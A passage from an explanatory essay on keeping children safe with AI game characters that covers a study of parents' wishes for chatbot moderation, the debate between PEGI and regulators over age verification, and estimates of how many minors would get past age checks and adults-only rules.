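Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. They showed each parent 12 short exchanges between a child and a chatbot. A language model had written the exchanges, and four other parents had helped select them. The exchanges looked harmless but had worried some parents. In one, a child asks whether she can climb on the roof to see the stars better.

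Parents often objected that the chatbot had missed what was behind a child's question. They wanted it to ask what the child meant, correct misunderstandings, use language suited to her age, explain any refusal and refer her to a person when she needed one. Existing controls mostly determine whether, when and where a child can use AI. A parent who can only switch the blacksmith off can't set him to suggest that the girl talk to her grandmother about the dog.

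Most of the parents also wanted an alert, such as a text message, when their child raised a sensitive subject. Alerts would spare them from reading hours of ordinary game conversation. But they could endanger the girl whose uncle hits her or the boy who thinks he is gay, for the same reasons that letting parents read a character's memory could. Parents who got many false alarms might also stop reading the alerts.

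The study is small, concerns general chatbots, and shows parents single exchanges instead of three weeks of visits. It also records what parents say they want, which may be more than they would use. Driscoll and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of parents didn't know that their teenager had used generative AI.

### The argument over a "silver bullet"

PEGI's director, Dirk Bosmans, thinks governments expect too much of age verification. In an AFP interview published as The Star's *PEGI chief*, he warned against "silver bullets", pointed to data protection organisations' worries, and said there was concern that Australian children were getting round the social media ban, sometimes with their parents' help. He called trying to protect children without their parents "the biggest mistake you can make", and argued that if parents decide their 13-year-old may play a game rated 16, no technical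 or legal enforcement will make a difference.

Bosmans runs the games industry's own rating system, which has an interest in avoiding stricter laws. His point about parents is still good, and his organisation's survey partly supports it. But it also shows how much would depend on parents who don't follow ratings or use controls.

Regulators reply that an imperfect check can still reduce risk. eSafety (2025) said Roblox's plan to estimate ages showed what current technology could do, while urging parents to stay vigilant. Ofcom wants services to enforce their own minimum ages with "highly effective age assurance", because 72% of children aged 8 to 12 use sites and apps meant for people aged 13 and over. Roblox answered that the law doesn't require it to use such checks and that its own minimum age is five.

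Neither side thinks a face scan is enough, so they disagree less than the phrase "silver bullet" suggests. They differ over what should happen to a child whose parents do nothing, and the regulators have the better case on that question.

### If a tenth of minors pass as adults

Suppose a tenth of minors on a platform pass as adults. Nobody has published a measured rate for games, but by the rough calculation above, the face check alone might let through about 7%, and borrowed accounts would add to that.

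On a platform with 100,000 minors, an adults-only rule would then keep 90,000 of them away from a blacksmith character that remembers players, which is a benefit if that memory is harmful. But if Roblox's reported age split were accurate and every adult passed the check, about one in five accounts with access to Restricted games would still belong to a minor. The rule is therefore useful for reducing exposure, but a developer can't treat everyone in an adults-only game as an adult.

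Where a platform enforces age ratings with age checks, a child who gets past the check also gets past the rating. Elsewhere, ratings depend on parents, about 40% of whom say they always follow them. Ratings are useful to those parents, but they are the weakest of the four approaches when used alone.

Limiting the character's conversation to the game holds up best when age checks fail, because the limit also covers the 10,000 minors who pass as adults. The difficulty is still whether a language model can stay on the subject. Design rules, including those on guilt, secrecy and selling, hold up equally well if the studio applies them to every player and leaves personal memory off by default. If the studio applies them only to known minors, they won't protect those 10,000.

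Adults would lose little if a village blacksmith character followed the children's rules with everyone, but they would lose much more in a romance game, where the relationship is the main attraction. A studio that wants to offer a romance game should ask for proof of age from a document or set the face check's cutoff well above 18, and accept that some adults will refuse the check.
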